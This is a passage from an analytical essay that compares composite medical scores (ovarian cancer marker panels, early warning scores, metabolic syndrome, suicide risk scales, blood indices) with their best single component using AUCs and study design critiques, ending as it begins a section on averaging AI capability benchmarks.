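O'Shannessy and colleagues reported a bigger gain, with an AUC of 0.91 for a panel of markers against 0.84 for CA-125. They compared 176 women who had serous ovarian cancer, the most common type, with only 20 healthy women. Here the non-events are the smaller group, so they limit the precision. By the variance formula given earlier, the 95% confidence interval for CA-125's AUC runs from about 0.75 to 0.93. At a 5% false-positive rate, the cutoff would depend on a single healthy woman. Fitting weights to several markers with so few healthy women can also make the panel's AUC considerably higher than it would be in new patients.

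A panel's lead over CA-125 usually shrinks when it is tested on new patients. *Osteopontin, Macrophage Migration Inhibitory Factor and Anti-Interleukin-8 Autoantibodies Complement CA125 for Detection of Early Stage Ovarian Cancer* describes a four-marker panel that had an AUC of 0.985 in early-stage disease, against 0.885 for CA-125. In an independent group of 71 early-stage patients and 131 healthy women, the panel had an AUC of 0.974, against 0.947 for CA-125. The lead fell from 0.100 to 0.027, mostly because CA-125 did much better in the second group. The researchers may have chosen markers that made up for weaknesses CA-125 happened to show in the first sample. The remaining lead is still a real result on new data, and among the better ones for panels, but the comparison was again between diagnosed patients and healthy women.

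A panel can also have a lower AUC than CA-125 alone and still look useful. In *A MYC-Driven Plasma Polyamine Signature for Early Detection of Ovarian Cancer*, a panel of CA-125 and two other substances had an AUC of 0.95 in 61 new early-stage patients and 71 healthy women, while CA-125 alone had 0.96. But the paper reports significantly better sensitivity for the panel at strict cutoffs, which could be an important advantage in screening. With only 71 healthy women, a false-positive rate below 1% means no false positives, and one woman with an unusual score can move the cutoff a long way.

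### The rival is sometimes HE4

In *Comprehensive Serum Profiling for the Discovery of Epithelial Ovarian Cancer Biomarkers*, Yip, Chen and colleagues (2011) criticize several earlier panels. One was the panel that Autelitano and colleagues later retested. Its first study reported a sensitivity of 94.1% and a false-positive rate of 6.9%, but the cases and controls came from different populations. Another, OvaSure, had a reported sensitivity of 95.3% and a false-positive rate of 0.6%, but other researchers challenged its study design and choice of patients.

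Yip and colleagues avoided this problem in their own study. Eleven centers took blood from women awaiting surgery for suspected ovarian cancer, before anyone knew the diagnosis. Of the 499 women analyzed, 149 had cancer and 350 had benign conditions. The team measured 259 markers in all of them.

| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| CA-125 alone | 0.907 |
| The five OVA1 markers | 0.912 |
| HE4 alone | 0.933 |
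| The nine best markers combined | 0.950 |

The nine-marker panel's AUC is 0.043 higher than CA-125's but only 0.017 higher than that of HE4, a protein that rises less often than CA-125 in benign conditions. Yip and colleagues chose the nine markers from 259 candidates using the same women on whom they measured the panel's AUC, so some of that 0.017 is probably due to overfitting. They acknowledge that they had not yet validated the panel.

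OVA1 is a commercial panel that combines CA-125 with four other proteins. The FDA cleared it in 2009 for certain women about to have surgery for an ovarian mass. Even with weights fitted to these women, its markers barely improved on CA-125 and did worse than HE4, which the panel leaves out. Yip and colleagues also summarize results among patients of non-specialists, where adding OVA1 to the doctor's own assessment raised sensitivity from 72.2% to 91.7% but also raised the false-positive rate from 17.3% to 58.4%. Both rates typically rise when a positive result on any part counts as positive overall.

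The best single component depends on the controls. Among women with a mass, HE4 did better than CA-125. In the study by Terry and colleagues, where the controls were women without cancer, CA-125 had an AUC of 0.92 and HE4 had an AUC of 0.84 in the six months before diagnosis. A panel should therefore have to beat HE4 if it is meant for women with a mass, and CA-125 if it is meant for screening.

### Blood taken before diagnosis

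A screening test has to work on women who feel well, months before anyone suspects cancer. Testing this requires storing blood from a large group of healthy women and waiting years to see who falls ill. The Prostate, Lung, Colorectal and Ovarian (PLCO) trial, an American study of cancer screening, had stored such blood, and researchers used it for a coordinated comparison of ovarian markers published in 2011.

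In *Ovarian cancer biomarker performance in prostate, lung, colorectal, and ovarian cancer screening trial specimens*, Cramer, Bast and colleagues (2011) first ranked 49 markers in blood taken from 180 women at diagnosis and from 660 controls. The five best markers each detected 40% to 73% of the cancers at a 5% false-positive rate. They then tested 35 markers in blood from the PLCO screening trial, using samples from 118 women later diagnosed with ovarian cancer and 474 matched controls. CA-125 was the best marker in both sets.

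Four of the top five markers did as well or better in blood taken within six months of diagnosis. The exception was transthyretin, one of the proteins in OVA1. Transthyretin levels fall in many illnesses, so they may reflect how sick a woman is by diagnosis more than whether she has a tumor. According to the review *Ovarian cancer screening*, CA-125 detected 86% of the cancers in this six-month window and HE4 detected 73%. Every marker did worse in samples taken earlier.

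Zhu, Pinsky and colleagues (2011), in *A framework for evaluating biomarkers for early detection*, tested the panels themselves. They followed a plan fixed in advance, and the laboratories did not know which samples came from future patients. Five research groups' models, each with six to eight markers, faced CA-125 alone in 67 women diagnosed within a year of giving blood and 476 matched controls. The comparison had three steps:

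1. They applied the models exactly as their developers had built them on earlier data. One performed about as well as CA-125, with an AUC of 0.892, a sensitivity of 69.2% and a false-positive rate of 3.4%. The other four did worse than CA-125.
2. They rebuilt the models on part of the PLCO samples and tested them on the rest. The pattern was similar.
3. They searched for a new model using all 28 markers. It did not improve on CA-125 either.

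*Proteomic biomarkers in combination with CA 125*, which reports on one part of the PLCO effort, cites an earlier study in which a set of proteins and CA-125 together detected 84% of stage I cancers at diagnosis with a 2% false-positive rate, significantly more than CA-125 alone. None of the five panels outperformed CA-125 by a similar margin in blood taken before diagnosis.

The first step is the best evidence against the panels, because nothing in it depended on the PLCO results. The third step is weaker evidence because 67 events and 28 markers gave only two to three events per marker, far too few to find good weights even if they exist. The comparison could also have missed a small gain. If the AUC estimates for a panel and CA-125 correlate at 0.75 to 0.9, a test with these numbers of women has 80% power only for a difference of about 0.03 to 0.04.

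Terry and colleagues raise another objection to samples from screening trials. Doctors in those trials used CA-125 to look for cancer, so they preferentially found the tumors that produce it. *Serial Patterns of Ovarian Cancer Biomarkers in a Prediagnosis Longitudinal Dataset* (Blyuss, Gentry-Maharaj and colleagues, 2015) has this problem. It used blood from a British screening trial, and screening based on CA-125 had detected 43 of the 47 cancers it studied. CA-125 was therefore almost certain to do well on them. Its AUC was 0.957, compared with 0.967 for a panel of CA-125, HE4 and glycodelin (another protein).

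That difference was not significant (p = 0.206). With the cutoff set to keep the false-positive rate below 10%, the panel caught 43 of the 47 cancers and CA-125 caught 42. If the true gain is 0.01, showing it with 80% power would take about five times as many women, or roughly 230 cancers. Blyuss and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the extra markers can improve sensitivity. One additional cancer doesn't establish that, particularly because they fitted the panel to the same women they tested it on. They did find significantly higher HE4 in the cancers that screening had missed, but there were only four.

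Blood from women outside a screening program avoids the bias toward CA-125. Terry and colleagues used the European Prospective Investigation into Cancer and Nutrition (EPIC), which collected blood from 226,673 women in the 1990s and followed them under ordinary care. They measured four markers in 197 women diagnosed within three years and about 725 controls. CA-125 was still the best single marker, so the way trials find cancers cannot fully explain its lead. Combinations did "modestly, but significantly better" than any single marker. In a commentary on the study, *EPIC Early Detection of Ovarian Cancer*, Skates (2016) calls the improvement from adding HE4 marginal.

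A marginal gain is about what the two-component formula predicts. With AUCs of 0.92 and 0.84, the best combination of CA-125 and HE4 would reach 0.96 if they were uncorrelated, 0.94 at a correlation of 0.3 and just over 0.92 at a correlation of 0.57. The last correlation comes from a later dataset that mixed patients with healthy women, so the correlation within each group is probably lower. The formula also assumes equal spreads, which cancer markers seldom have. Still, HE4 is a good marker whose information mostly overlaps with that from CA-125.

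Earlier panels may have been limited because researchers kept testing the same few proteins. In *Prospective evaluation of 92 serum protein biomarkers for early detection of ovarian cancer*, Mukama, Fortner and colleagues (2022) measured 92 cancer-related proteins in 91 EPIC women diagnosed within 18 months of giving blood and 182 matched controls. They corrected the AUCs for optimism with 1,000 bootstrap resamples. Nine proteins, including CA-125, had an AUC of at least 0.70 in the last nine months before diagnosis. They paired CA-125 with each of the other eight, and no pair discriminated better than CA-125 alone.

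This study used the same cohort as Terry's, so the two are not independent. Its confidence intervals also look too narrow. For CA-125 over the full 18 months, the published interval is 0.75 to 0.79, but with 91 events the variance formula gives about 0.71 to 0.83. With an interval that wide, the study could easily have missed a small gain.

In these studies, the time between the blood draw and diagnosis matters more than the choice between CA-125 and a panel. The next table splits the AUCs at six months before diagnosis for Blyuss and colleagues and at nine months for Mukama and colleagues.

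| Study | Score | Close to diagnosis | Earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blyuss and colleagues | CA-125 | 0.976 | 0.763 |
| Blyuss and colleagues | CA-125, HE4 and glycodelin | 0.982 | 0.789 |
| Mukama and colleagues | CA-125 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Mukama and colleagues | HE4 | 0.86 | 0.63 |

CA-125's performance falls by 0.12 to 0.21 when blood is drawn a few months earlier before diagnosis, while the panel adds at most 0.03. HE4 performs as well as CA-125 close to diagnosis, but its performance falls faster in earlier samples. A better test would save the most lives by detecting cancer in those earlier samples, where the extra markers are also weak.

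### Newer panels and repeated tests

DELFI-Pro, published in 2025, combines the proteins CA-125 and HE4 with many measurements of cell-free DNA, the fragments of DNA that circulate in blood. Its developers reported that it outperformed both proteins. Wood and colleagues (2025), in *Simpler predictive models provide higher accuracy for ovarian cancer detection*, reanalyzed the public data and fitted a logistic regression to the two proteins alone. In cross-validation on the European samples used to build them, both models had an AUC of 0.96 for telling cancer patients from healthy women. On separate American samples, the two-protein model had an AUC of 0.99 and DELFI-Pro had 0.93.

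Wood and colleagues traced the problem to batch effects, which are differences caused by how a laboratory handled a group of samples. Of the 94 cancer samples used to build the model, 42 had a different label from the rest and markedly different DNA values. A model trained on them could learn to recognize the batch instead of the disease, and this would raise its cross-validation score because the held-out samples came from the same batches. After Wood and colleagues removed the 42 samples, DELFI-Pro did no better in cross-validation than CA-125 alone.

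In PeerJ's *Review History* for the paper, a reviewer objected that a classifier chosen for its results on a validation set will look good on that set by definition. The warning is fair, but DELFI-Pro's developers had also built a two-protein model with an AUC of 0.98 on the American samples, so the simpler score's lead doesn't depend on choices Wood and colleagues made. The reanalysis also supports choosing a simple comparison score to suit the task. Its model for healthy women gave CA-125 and HE4 similar weights, while its model for women with a mass relied almost entirely on HE4. But all the cancers were already diagnosed, so an AUC of 0.99 is weak evidence of how well a score would work in screening.

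CA-125 therefore remains the component to beat in screening, and HE4 is the only marker that has repeatedly shown a small gain when added to it. Measuring CA-125 repeatedly and using its rise, one of the subtractions that Bansal and Pepe describe, has brought a larger improvement. Clinical OMICs' *More ovarian cancer detected if biomarker velocities are scrutinized* reports that tracking the change over time detected 86% of invasive cancers, while fixed cutoffs would have detected 41% or 48%, depending on the cutoff. This comparison somewhat overstates tracking's advantage, because some of the cancers it caught early might have crossed the fixed cutoff at the next annual test.

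A program that screened 7,856 postmenopausal women also began with annual CA-125 tests and tracked changes in the results. MDedge's *Two-Step Strategy Improves Early-Stage Ovarian Cancer Detection* reports that most of the cancers the program found were stage I or II. The program had no comparison group, so it cannot show how a panel would have done in the same women.

HE4 may be more useful as a second test than as part of a composite score. Urban, Thorpe and colleagues (2011), in *Potential role of HE4 in multimodal screening for epithelial ovarian cancer*, used PLCO samples to compare HE4 and ultrasound as the test that follows a rising CA-125. HE4 confirmed 27 of 39 cancers and ultrasound confirmed 17. Used this way, HE4 is needed only for the few women whose CA-125 is rising, to reduce the false alarms that would otherwise lead to surgery.

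## Clinical scores against a single sign, test or question

The ovarian panels had to beat CA-125, a marker far better than most of the others they contained. Early warning scores combine vital signs, none of which predicts that a patient will get worse nearly as well as CA-125 detects ovarian cancer. Nurses on hospital wards regularly measure breathing, pulse, blood pressure and temperature, and the score adds points for every reading outside the normal range, so that staff notice when a patient is getting worse.

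### Early warning scores

The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which Britain's Royal College of Physicians developed in 2012, gives up to 3 points each for respiratory rate, oxygen saturation, temperature, systolic blood pressure, pulse and consciousness. It adds 2 points if the patient is receiving extra oxygen, so the total runs from 0 to 20. NEWS2 is the updated version, and the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) is a similar, older score.

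In *Predicting Cardiac Arrest on the Wards*, Churpek, Yuen and colleagues (2012) compared MEWS with single vital signs. They matched 88 patients who had a cardiac arrest on the wards of a university hospital with 352 others on the same ward at the same time, and used the most abnormal reading from the 48 hours before the arrest. In *Prognostic value of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS2) and component physiology*, Scott, Tavaré and colleagues (2022) compared NEWS2 with its parts in 1,071 patients with COVID-19 at four English hospital trusts, using the first full set of readings. The outcome was death within two days, which occurred in 3.8% of patients, or about 41 people.

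| Predictor | AUC for cardiac arrest | AUC for death within two days, COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Full score | 0.77 (MEWS) | 0.77 (NEWS2) |
| Extra oxygen | not reported | 0.71 |
| Respiratory rate | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Oxygen saturation | not reported | 0.65 |
| Heart rate | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Blood pressure | 0.60 (diastolic) | 0.56 (systolic) |
| Temperature | not reported | 0.53 |
| Consciousness | not reported | 0.53 |

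The composite's AUC is higher than that of the best single sign by 0.05 in one study and 0.06 in the other. The confidence intervals overlap in both studies, but overlap is a poor test of the difference when both scores come from the same patients. If the two AUC estimates correlate at 0.5 to 0.75, the difference is about 1.6 to 2.3 standard errors for cardiac arrest and 1.8 to 2.5 for the COVID-19 deaths. Each result is borderline alone, but together they are fairly good evidence for the composite.

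Two biases work in opposite directions. The comparison favours the best single sign because it was chosen from several using the same data, whereas the point systems were fixed beforehand. It also puts single signs at a disadvantage because Scott and colleagues tested each part as the 0 to 3 points on the scoring card, and a respiratory rate in breaths per minute would have ranked patients more finely.

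NEWS2's advantage over extra oxygen alone, its best part, seems surprising given the break-even formula. Four of its seven parts had AUCs of 0.53 to 0.56, barely better than chance. If all seven counted equally and followed bell curves, their sum would beat extra oxygen only if the average correlation between parts was below about 0.05. But a sum of raw points gives more weight to the parts that vary more, and here those included the best ones. Extra oxygen added 2 points at once for 45% of patients. Only 16% scored above zero for consciousness at any point in their hospital stay, so it hardly changed most patients' totals.

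Scott and colleagues do not report the correlations between the parts of the score, but their data suggest that one part can be normal when another is very abnormal. Of the 57 patients with the worst score for oxygen saturation, 28 had a normal respiratory rate. Doctors called this "silent hypoxia" during the pandemic, and it may help explain why respiratory rate predicted less well in this study than in the cardiac arrest study.

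Respiratory rate is otherwise the usual candidate for best single sign. Churpek, Adhikari and Edelson (2016), in *The value of vital sign trends for detecting clinical deterioration*, followed patients at five hospitals over five years, built their models on 60% of the data and tested them on the rest. According to the review *The value of vital sign trends in predicting and monitoring clinical deterioration*, respiratory rate was their most accurate predictor, with or without its trend. Adding trends slightly improved the accuracy of every vital sign. A ward choosing a single sign in advance would therefore have had good reason to pick respiratory rate, but in a COVID-19 ward that choice would have been wrong.

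The predictive values are low even when the composite performs better. Among the COVID-19 patients, 12.0% of those with a NEWS2 of 7 or more died within two days, compared with 3.0% of those below 7. A cutoff of 7 flagged 99 patients, including about 12 of the 41 who died in that period. A cutoff of 3 identified about 36 of the 41 but flagged half of all patients, and only 6.7% of those flagged died within two days. The cardiac arrest study can't provide predictive values because its design set the ratio of cases to controls at one to four.

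Composites also differ from each other about as much as a composite differs from its best part. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations* cites a systematic review in which the CART score had an AUC of about 0.84 for cardiac arrest and MEWS about 0.78. CART did better with fewer but better predictors. It uses only respiratory rate, heart rate, diastolic blood pressure and age, with weights from a regression. This fits Churpek and colleagues' 2012 criticism that MEWS includes poor predictors such as temperature and omits diastolic pressure.

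A rule added for good medical reasons can also make a composite worse. NEWS2 has a second oxygen scale for patients whose lungs fail to clear carbon dioxide, because lower oxygen levels are normal for them. *A comparison of the ability of the National Early Warning Score* covered 251,266 hospital admissions, including 48,898 of patients at risk of this problem. In that group, NEWS2 predicted death within 24 hours of a reading less well than the original NEWS did, with an AUC of 0.860 compared with 0.881.

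#### One extreme reading as a trigger

Under the official NEWS protocol, a nurse calls a doctor when the total reaches 5 or when any single sign scores 3. Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues (2014), in *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important*, tested the single-sign rule. They compared the risk of a serious outcome in the next 24 hours between sets of readings with the same total of 3, 4 or 5, with and without a single score of 3. They also compared how much work each rule creates for doctors. They concluded that the total matters more than a single high score.

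*A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration*, by contrast, claims that a system based on single signs outperforms NEWS. It attributes this partly to a lower activation threshold. But lowering the threshold of any score catches more patients and raises more false alarms, so a fair test would lower the NEWS cutoff until both systems raised the same number of false alarms.

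The paper makes a stronger point by citing a 2021 systematic review from Cochrane, an international network of medical researchers. The review concluded that early warning scores and the emergency teams called in response may make little or no difference to hospital deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care.

### The metabolic syndrome

A person has metabolic syndrome if at least three of five findings are present: a large waist, high triglycerides (a fat in the blood), low HDL cholesterol, raised blood pressure and raised fasting glucose. Doctors have used it to identify people at risk of diabetes and heart disease. The definition reduces each measurement to yes or no, weights the findings equally, and then reduces the total to yes or no.

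Sattar, McConnachie and colleagues (2008), in *Can metabolic syndrome usefully predict cardiovascular disease and diabetes?*, tested the syndrome as a predictor in two groups of older people without diabetes. In the first group, 287 of 4,812 men and women aged 70 to 82 developed diabetes in about three years. People with the syndrome developed it at 4.4 times the rate of people without the syndrome. For raised fasting glucose alone, the ratio was 18.4.

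This result is lopsided, but it is a ratio of rates rather than an AUC. The ratio compares people above one cutoff with people below it, so a strict cutoff can give a high ratio and still miss most cases. Fasting glucose also has an advantage here because doctors diagnose diabetes by measuring glucose, so someone just below the diagnostic limit needs only a small rise to reach it. The other four findings predict diabetes less directly, and giving all five equal weight dilutes the contribution of glucose. For example, someone with normal glucose and three other findings has the syndrome, but someone with high glucose and only one other finding doesn't.

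No component has that advantage for heart disease and stroke, but the syndrome still predicted them poorly. Among people in the first group who had neither disease at the start, those with the syndrome developed cardiovascular disease at 1.07 times the rate of the others (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.32). In the second group, 2,737 British men aged 60 to 79, the ratio was 1.27. The two groups had 772 and 440 cardiovascular events, so a large effect would have been hard to miss. The cutoffs for body size, triglycerides and glucose were not associated with cardiovascular disease in either group. Three of the five parts therefore added little except noise, as pulse and temperature did for the COVID-19 patients, but the syndrome gives them full weight.

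*Does the metabolic syndrome improve identification of individuals at risk of type 2 diabetes and/or cardiovascular disease?* (Stern, Williams and colleagues, 2004) compared the metabolic syndrome with fitted risk models in people from San Antonio and Mexico City.

| Outcome and place | Sensitivity of the syndrome | False-positive rate | Equivalent AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, San Antonio | 66% | 28% | 0.69 |
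| Diabetes, Mexico City | 62% | 39% | 0.62 |
| Cardiovascular disease, San Antonio | 67% | 34% | 0.67 |

The last column can be calculated from the other two, because the AUC of a yes/no rule is the average of its sensitivity and the share of non-events it does not flag. At the same false-positive rates, the fitted models caught significantly more cases than the syndrome did, and adding the syndrome did not improve them. These models are also composites. The diabetes model uses several of the same measurements, including fasting glucose, but keeps their full scales and weights them by how well they predict. The comparison is therefore evidence against the syndrome's way of combining the measurements, but it does not show whether a composite of them can beat glucose alone.

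Defenders of the syndrome reply that it was never meant to estimate a person's absolute risk. Grundy, Cleeman and colleagues (2005), in *Diagnosis and Management of the Metabolic Syndrome*, note that it leaves out age, sex, smoking and total cholesterol. They see it as a way to find people with a high lifetime risk who would benefit from losing weight and exercising more. A study that follows people in their seventies for three years can't show whether it works for that purpose.

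Defenders can also cite more encouraging data than Sattar's. *The metabolic syndrome and cardiovascular risk* (Mottillo, Filion and colleagues, 2010) pooled 87 studies of about 950,000 people and found that the syndrome roughly doubled the risk of cardiovascular disease. The syndrome may well work better in younger people than in the elderly. But the doubled risk comes from comparing people who have the syndrome with people who don't, so it doesn't establish that the syndrome predicts better than blood pressure alone. Almost any count of harmful findings would show a doubled risk. The argument about lifetime risk is a reasonable case for treating people who have several mild problems, but it gives no reason to prefer the syndrome over its best component for prediction.

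### Suicide risk scales

Suicide is rare even among psychiatric patients, and hospitals have long used questionnaires to try to identify those most at risk. *Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments* (Carter, Milner and colleagues, 2017) pooled studies of these questionnaires. Of the people who scored as high risk, 5.5% later died by suicide and about 26% harmed themselves again. Most of the studies followed patients who were already at unusually high risk, so these percentages would be much lower in the general population.

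Quinlivan, Cooper and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive accuracy of risk scales following self-harm*, compared several scales with two overall ratings of risk, one by the clinician and one by the patient. They followed 483 adults whom English hospitals had referred to a psychiatric team after self-harm, of whom 145 (30%) returned within six months after harming themselves again. The scales did significantly worse than both the clinicians' and the patients' ratings. The clinicians' ratings had the highest AUC, 0.74. SAD PERSONS, a checklist that gives one point for each of ten characteristics, had the lowest, 0.55.

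The patient's rating is close to a true single question. The clinician's rating is a single number, but it follows an interview about past attempts, current plans, drinking and family, so it is better described as an unwritten composite. Its win is therefore better evidence that the checklists were bad than that single items beat composites. The clinician's rating may also have been more accurate than it looks, because patients whom clinicians rated as high risk probably received more care, and when care prevents self-harm, the rating appears wrong.

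SAD PERSONS failed partly because several of the features it scores, such as being male, are more typical of people who die by suicide than of people who repeat self-harm. At its usual cutoff, it identified only 1% of the patients who came back after harming themselves again. The Manchester Self-Harm Rule, which classes patients as higher risk if they have any of four features, identified 97% but flagged most patients.

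A single written question can also help predict the rarer outcomes. The last of the nine items on the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, asks how often the patient has had thoughts of death or self-harm in the past two weeks. Simon, Rutter and colleagues (2013), in *Does Response on the PHQ-9 Depression Questionnaire Predict Subsequent Suicide Attempt or Suicide Death?*, followed about 84,000 American outpatients. The risk of a suicide attempt within a year rose from 0.4% among those who answered "not at all" to 4% among those who answered "nearly every day", and the risk of death by suicide rose from 0.03% to 0.3%. The item still predicted attempts after adjustment for overall severity of depression, so it provided information beyond the total score.

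Despite the tenfold difference in risk, 96% of the people in the highest group made no attempt in the following year. That figure could not change much whether the item or the full questionnaire was used.

Past attempts are the other obvious single predictor, but their sensitivity is low. Bostwick, Pabbati and colleagues (2016), in *Suicide Attempt as a Risk Factor for Completed Suicide*, traced 1,490 people in one Minnesota county from their first recorded attempt. Of the 81 who died by suicide, 48 died in that first attempt, so a rule based on past attempts would have missed them. This is the best reason to expect a composite to help, since its other components can flag people with no past attempt.

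Statistical models built from medical records suggest that a better score is possible. In the records that Minus and colleagues used, logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.87 for self-harm, well above any of the hospital scales. The populations and outcomes differ too much for a direct comparison, and the model used data from millions of visits. But combining predictors can evidently do better than a ten-item checklist with an AUC of 0.55.

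### Overlapping blood indices

Many recent papers combine routine blood test results into indices, and then combine the indices with one another. The indices tend to correlate strongly because they often use some of the same results. Three papers from 2026 show how this overlap affects the comparison of AUCs. None of their outcomes was rare, with base rates of 41%, 21% and 26%, so their predictive values would not carry over to a rare disease.

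#### Five markers that nearly duplicate each other

Li, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Peripheral endocrine–nutritional machine learning signature predicts short-term response to neoadjuvant immunochemotherapy*, studied 738 patients with stomach cancer who received drug treatment before surgery. The event, a good response to treatment, occurred in the 302 patients who had no more than 10% of the tumor still alive at surgery. The composite combines five measures from blood taken before treatment: the stress hormone cortisol, the protein prealbumin, and three indices of nutrition or inflammation.

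The absolute correlations between the five measures ranged from 0.89 to 0.95. Some of this correlation comes from shared components. The prognostic nutritional index is albumin plus five times the lymphocyte count, and the other two indices each have one of those quantities in the denominator. Cortisol and prealbumin share no component with the other measures, so their high correlations are surprising. Limited redundancy was one of the stated criteria for choosing the five measures.

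| Score | AUC, all 738 patients |
|---|---|
| Five-marker composite | 0.848 |
| Prognostic nutritional index | 0.840 |
| C-reactive protein-to-albumin ratio | 0.839 |
| Cortisol | 0.829 |
| Prealbumin | 0.828 |
| Neutrophil-to-lymphocyte ratio | 0.826 |

The composite's AUC was 0.008 higher than the nutritional index's (p = 0.12). Elsewhere in the paper, the composite's AUC is 0.842, which would reduce the difference to 0.002. In outside hospitals, the AUC was 0.830 with all five markers and between 0.824 and 0.831 with one removed. Two inflammation markers alone also reached 0.830.

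The formula for sums predicts nearly this result. The correlations of about 0.92 are partly due to the difference between patients who responded and patients who didn't, and within each group they would be about 0.88. At that correlation, a plain sum of five equally good markers should have an AUC of about 0.844, and adding more markers that are just as good and just as correlated could raise it only to about 0.85.

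The study had enough events to rule out a gain of more than about 0.02, although a p-value of 0.12 often means that a study was too small. Here the p-value implies a standard error of about 0.005 for the difference, and so a 95% confidence interval from about −0.002 to 0.018. The markers' heavy overlap keeps the gain small and also makes the estimated difference precise enough to show this.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that most of the discrimination comes from nutrition, and say they kept all five markers for balance and ease of interpretation. Their abstract compares the composite with clinical staging; adding the composite to staging raised the AUC from 0.656 to 0.864. The nutritional index alone would probably have produced most of that improvement. The comparison with staging doesn't show that this index, which is calculated from two routine blood results, does about as well as the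 whole panel.

#### Equal weights and fitted weights

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A prealbumin-containing TyG–FPR–AISI composite*, tried to predict serious kidney injury in 325 intensive-care patients with sepsis, of whom 69 developed it within 48 hours. They averaged three standardized indices: TyG, which reflects blood sugar and fats; FPR, the ratio of the clotting protein fibrinogen to prealbumin; and AISI, which combines four blood cell counts. Unlike the stomach cancer markers, these three were only weakly correlated.

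The researchers had chosen equal weights in advance to avoid fitting weights to so few events, and they tested fitted weights as a check. The odds of kidney injury rose by a factor of 1.58 per standard deviation of the composite with equal weights and 1.54 with fitted weights. The fitted weights were 0.331, 0.655 and 0.248, so the second index counted about twice as much as either of the others. The two versions would still correlate at 0.92 if the indices were uncorrelated, so the choice between them hardly mattered.

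The next table gives the AUC after adding each score to a model with eight clinical variables, such as age and use of a ventilator.

| Added to the clinical model | AUC, same data | AUC, cross-validated |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.671 | 0.608 |
| Blood sugar and fat index | 0.677 | 0.614 |
| AISI | 0.683 | 0.621 |
| Fibrinogen-to-prealbumin ratio | 0.687 | 0.629 |
| Composite, fitted weights | 0.704 | 0.653 |
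| Composite, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.653 |

The optimism behind the drop from 0.706 to 0.653 comes mainly from estimating eight clinical weights with 69 events. The composite is an equal-weight average, so it has almost nothing to overfit, and the clinical model dropped even more without it, from 0.671 to 0.608.

After cross-validation, the composite's AUC was 0.024 higher than that of the best single index. This fits what the formulas predict for three weak predictors with little overlap, but with 69 events it could also be chance. One of the paper's own checks also makes the lead look fragile. AISI is very skewed, with enormous values in a few patients. When Gao and colleagues replaced it with its logarithm, the AUC of the model with the composite fell to 0.689 on the same data, against 0.687 for the model with the fibrinogen-to-prealbumin ratio alone. Nearly all of the lead had therefore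 depended on using a scale that lets extreme values dominate.

AISI also illustrates why a component's direction should come from prior knowledge. Its median was lower in patients who developed kidney injury than in those who didn't, although the difference was not significant. A high value was associated with a higher risk of injury only in the model with the clinical variables.

#### Keeping one index from each group

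Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive value of blood composite biomarkers for hemorrhagic transformation following mechanical thrombectomy*, studied 206 stroke patients who had a procedure to pull the clot out of a brain artery. The outcome was bleeding in the brain afterward, which 53 patients had. The researchers calculated nine indices from admission blood tests. To remove overlap, they grouped indices that correlated above 0.80 and kept one from each group.

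The four indices in the first group had correlations of 0.80 to 0.92. The glucose-to-lymphocyte ratio had an AUC of 0.729, significantly higher than those of the other three. The two indices in the second group correlated at 0.93. Their AUCs of 0.620 and 0.586 did not differ significantly, so the researchers kept the one with fewer ingredients. Three other indices belonged to no group. Adding the glucose-to-lymphocyte ratio to a model with six clinical variables raised the AUC from 0.852 to 0.882 (p = 0.057). None of the other indices raised it by more than about 0.01.

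This is a sensible way to shorten a list of near-duplicates, and choosing by simplicity when the AUCs can't be told apart avoids some fitting. But choosing by AUC is also a form of fitting, and the researchers seem to have applied the bootstrap correction, which lowered the AUC from 0.882 to 0.861, only after choosing the variables. When they cross-validated their variable selection model, its AUC fell much further, from 0.895 to 0.79. Also, 193 of the 206 patients had taken part in the group's earlier study, which had already used the glucose-to-lymphocyte ratio, so the ratio's success here is hardly a new test of it.

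The paper doesn't compare its nine indices with single blood tests, but its figures make the comparison possible. The test statistic for glucose alone implies an AUC of about 0.75, higher than that of any of the indices. For lymphocytes alone, the AUC is about 0.65. The same calculation gives 0.730 for the glucose-to-lymphocyte ratio, almost exactly the published value. So dividing glucose by lymphocytes gave a worse score than glucose alone.

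A ratio of two measurements ranks patients in the same order as the difference between the measurements' logarithms, so it is an unstandardized composite in which the measurement with more relative spread counts more. Among patients who didn't bleed, the middle half of lymphocyte counts ran from 0.87 to 1.90, more than a twofold range, while the middle half of glucose values ran only from 6.16 to 8.39. The ratio therefore depends more on lymphocytes, the weaker predictor. The reverse happened with NEWS2 in the COVID-19 patients.

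The six-variable model already contained glucose. To check what the ratio added, the researchers replaced it with 1 divided by the lymphocyte count and got the same AUC of 0.882. They interpret their checks as evidence of a real link between metabolism and immunity. A simpler reading is that lymphocytes add some information to glucose, and that the ratio adds nothing more when a model can weight the two separately.

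### What went with a win and what went with a tie

The early warning scores are the most convincing wins for composites, with a lead of about 0.05 in two settings. The fibrinogen composite may be a third, but its lead is smaller and less certain. In these cases the parts measured different things. A patient may be in danger from failing lungs, a failing heart or an infection, and no single sign detects all of these. The point systems and equal weights were also fixed before the composites were tested.

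The tie in stomach cancer is the easiest to explain. The five markers were almost equally good and overlapped so much that even perfect weights could have added little. The metabolic syndrome predicted diabetes less well than its best single component, and so did the glucose ratio for bleeding. Each had one component that was clearly better than the rest, and a rule that gave the weaker components too much influence. SAD PERSONS added up characteristics that had little to do with the event, while a clinician's single rating could take account of much more than the checklist.

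The base rate does not explain why some composites beat their best single component and others only tied with it. NEWS2 did better when 3.8% of patients had an event, and the stomach cancer panel tied when 41% did. Having few events made the conclusions less certain. With 302 events and heavily overlapping markers, Li and colleagues could rule out all but a trivial gain. NEWS2's much larger lead was only borderline significant because it rested on 41 deaths.

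## Averages of capability benchmarks against one benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for testing AI models. Several organizations combine many benchmarks into one composite score for each model. Someone choosing a model can use that score or a single benchmark, much as a doctor can use a panel or CA-125 alone. The outcome is usually a quantity, such as how often people prefer a model's answers, so this section uses correlation with the outcome instead of the AUC.

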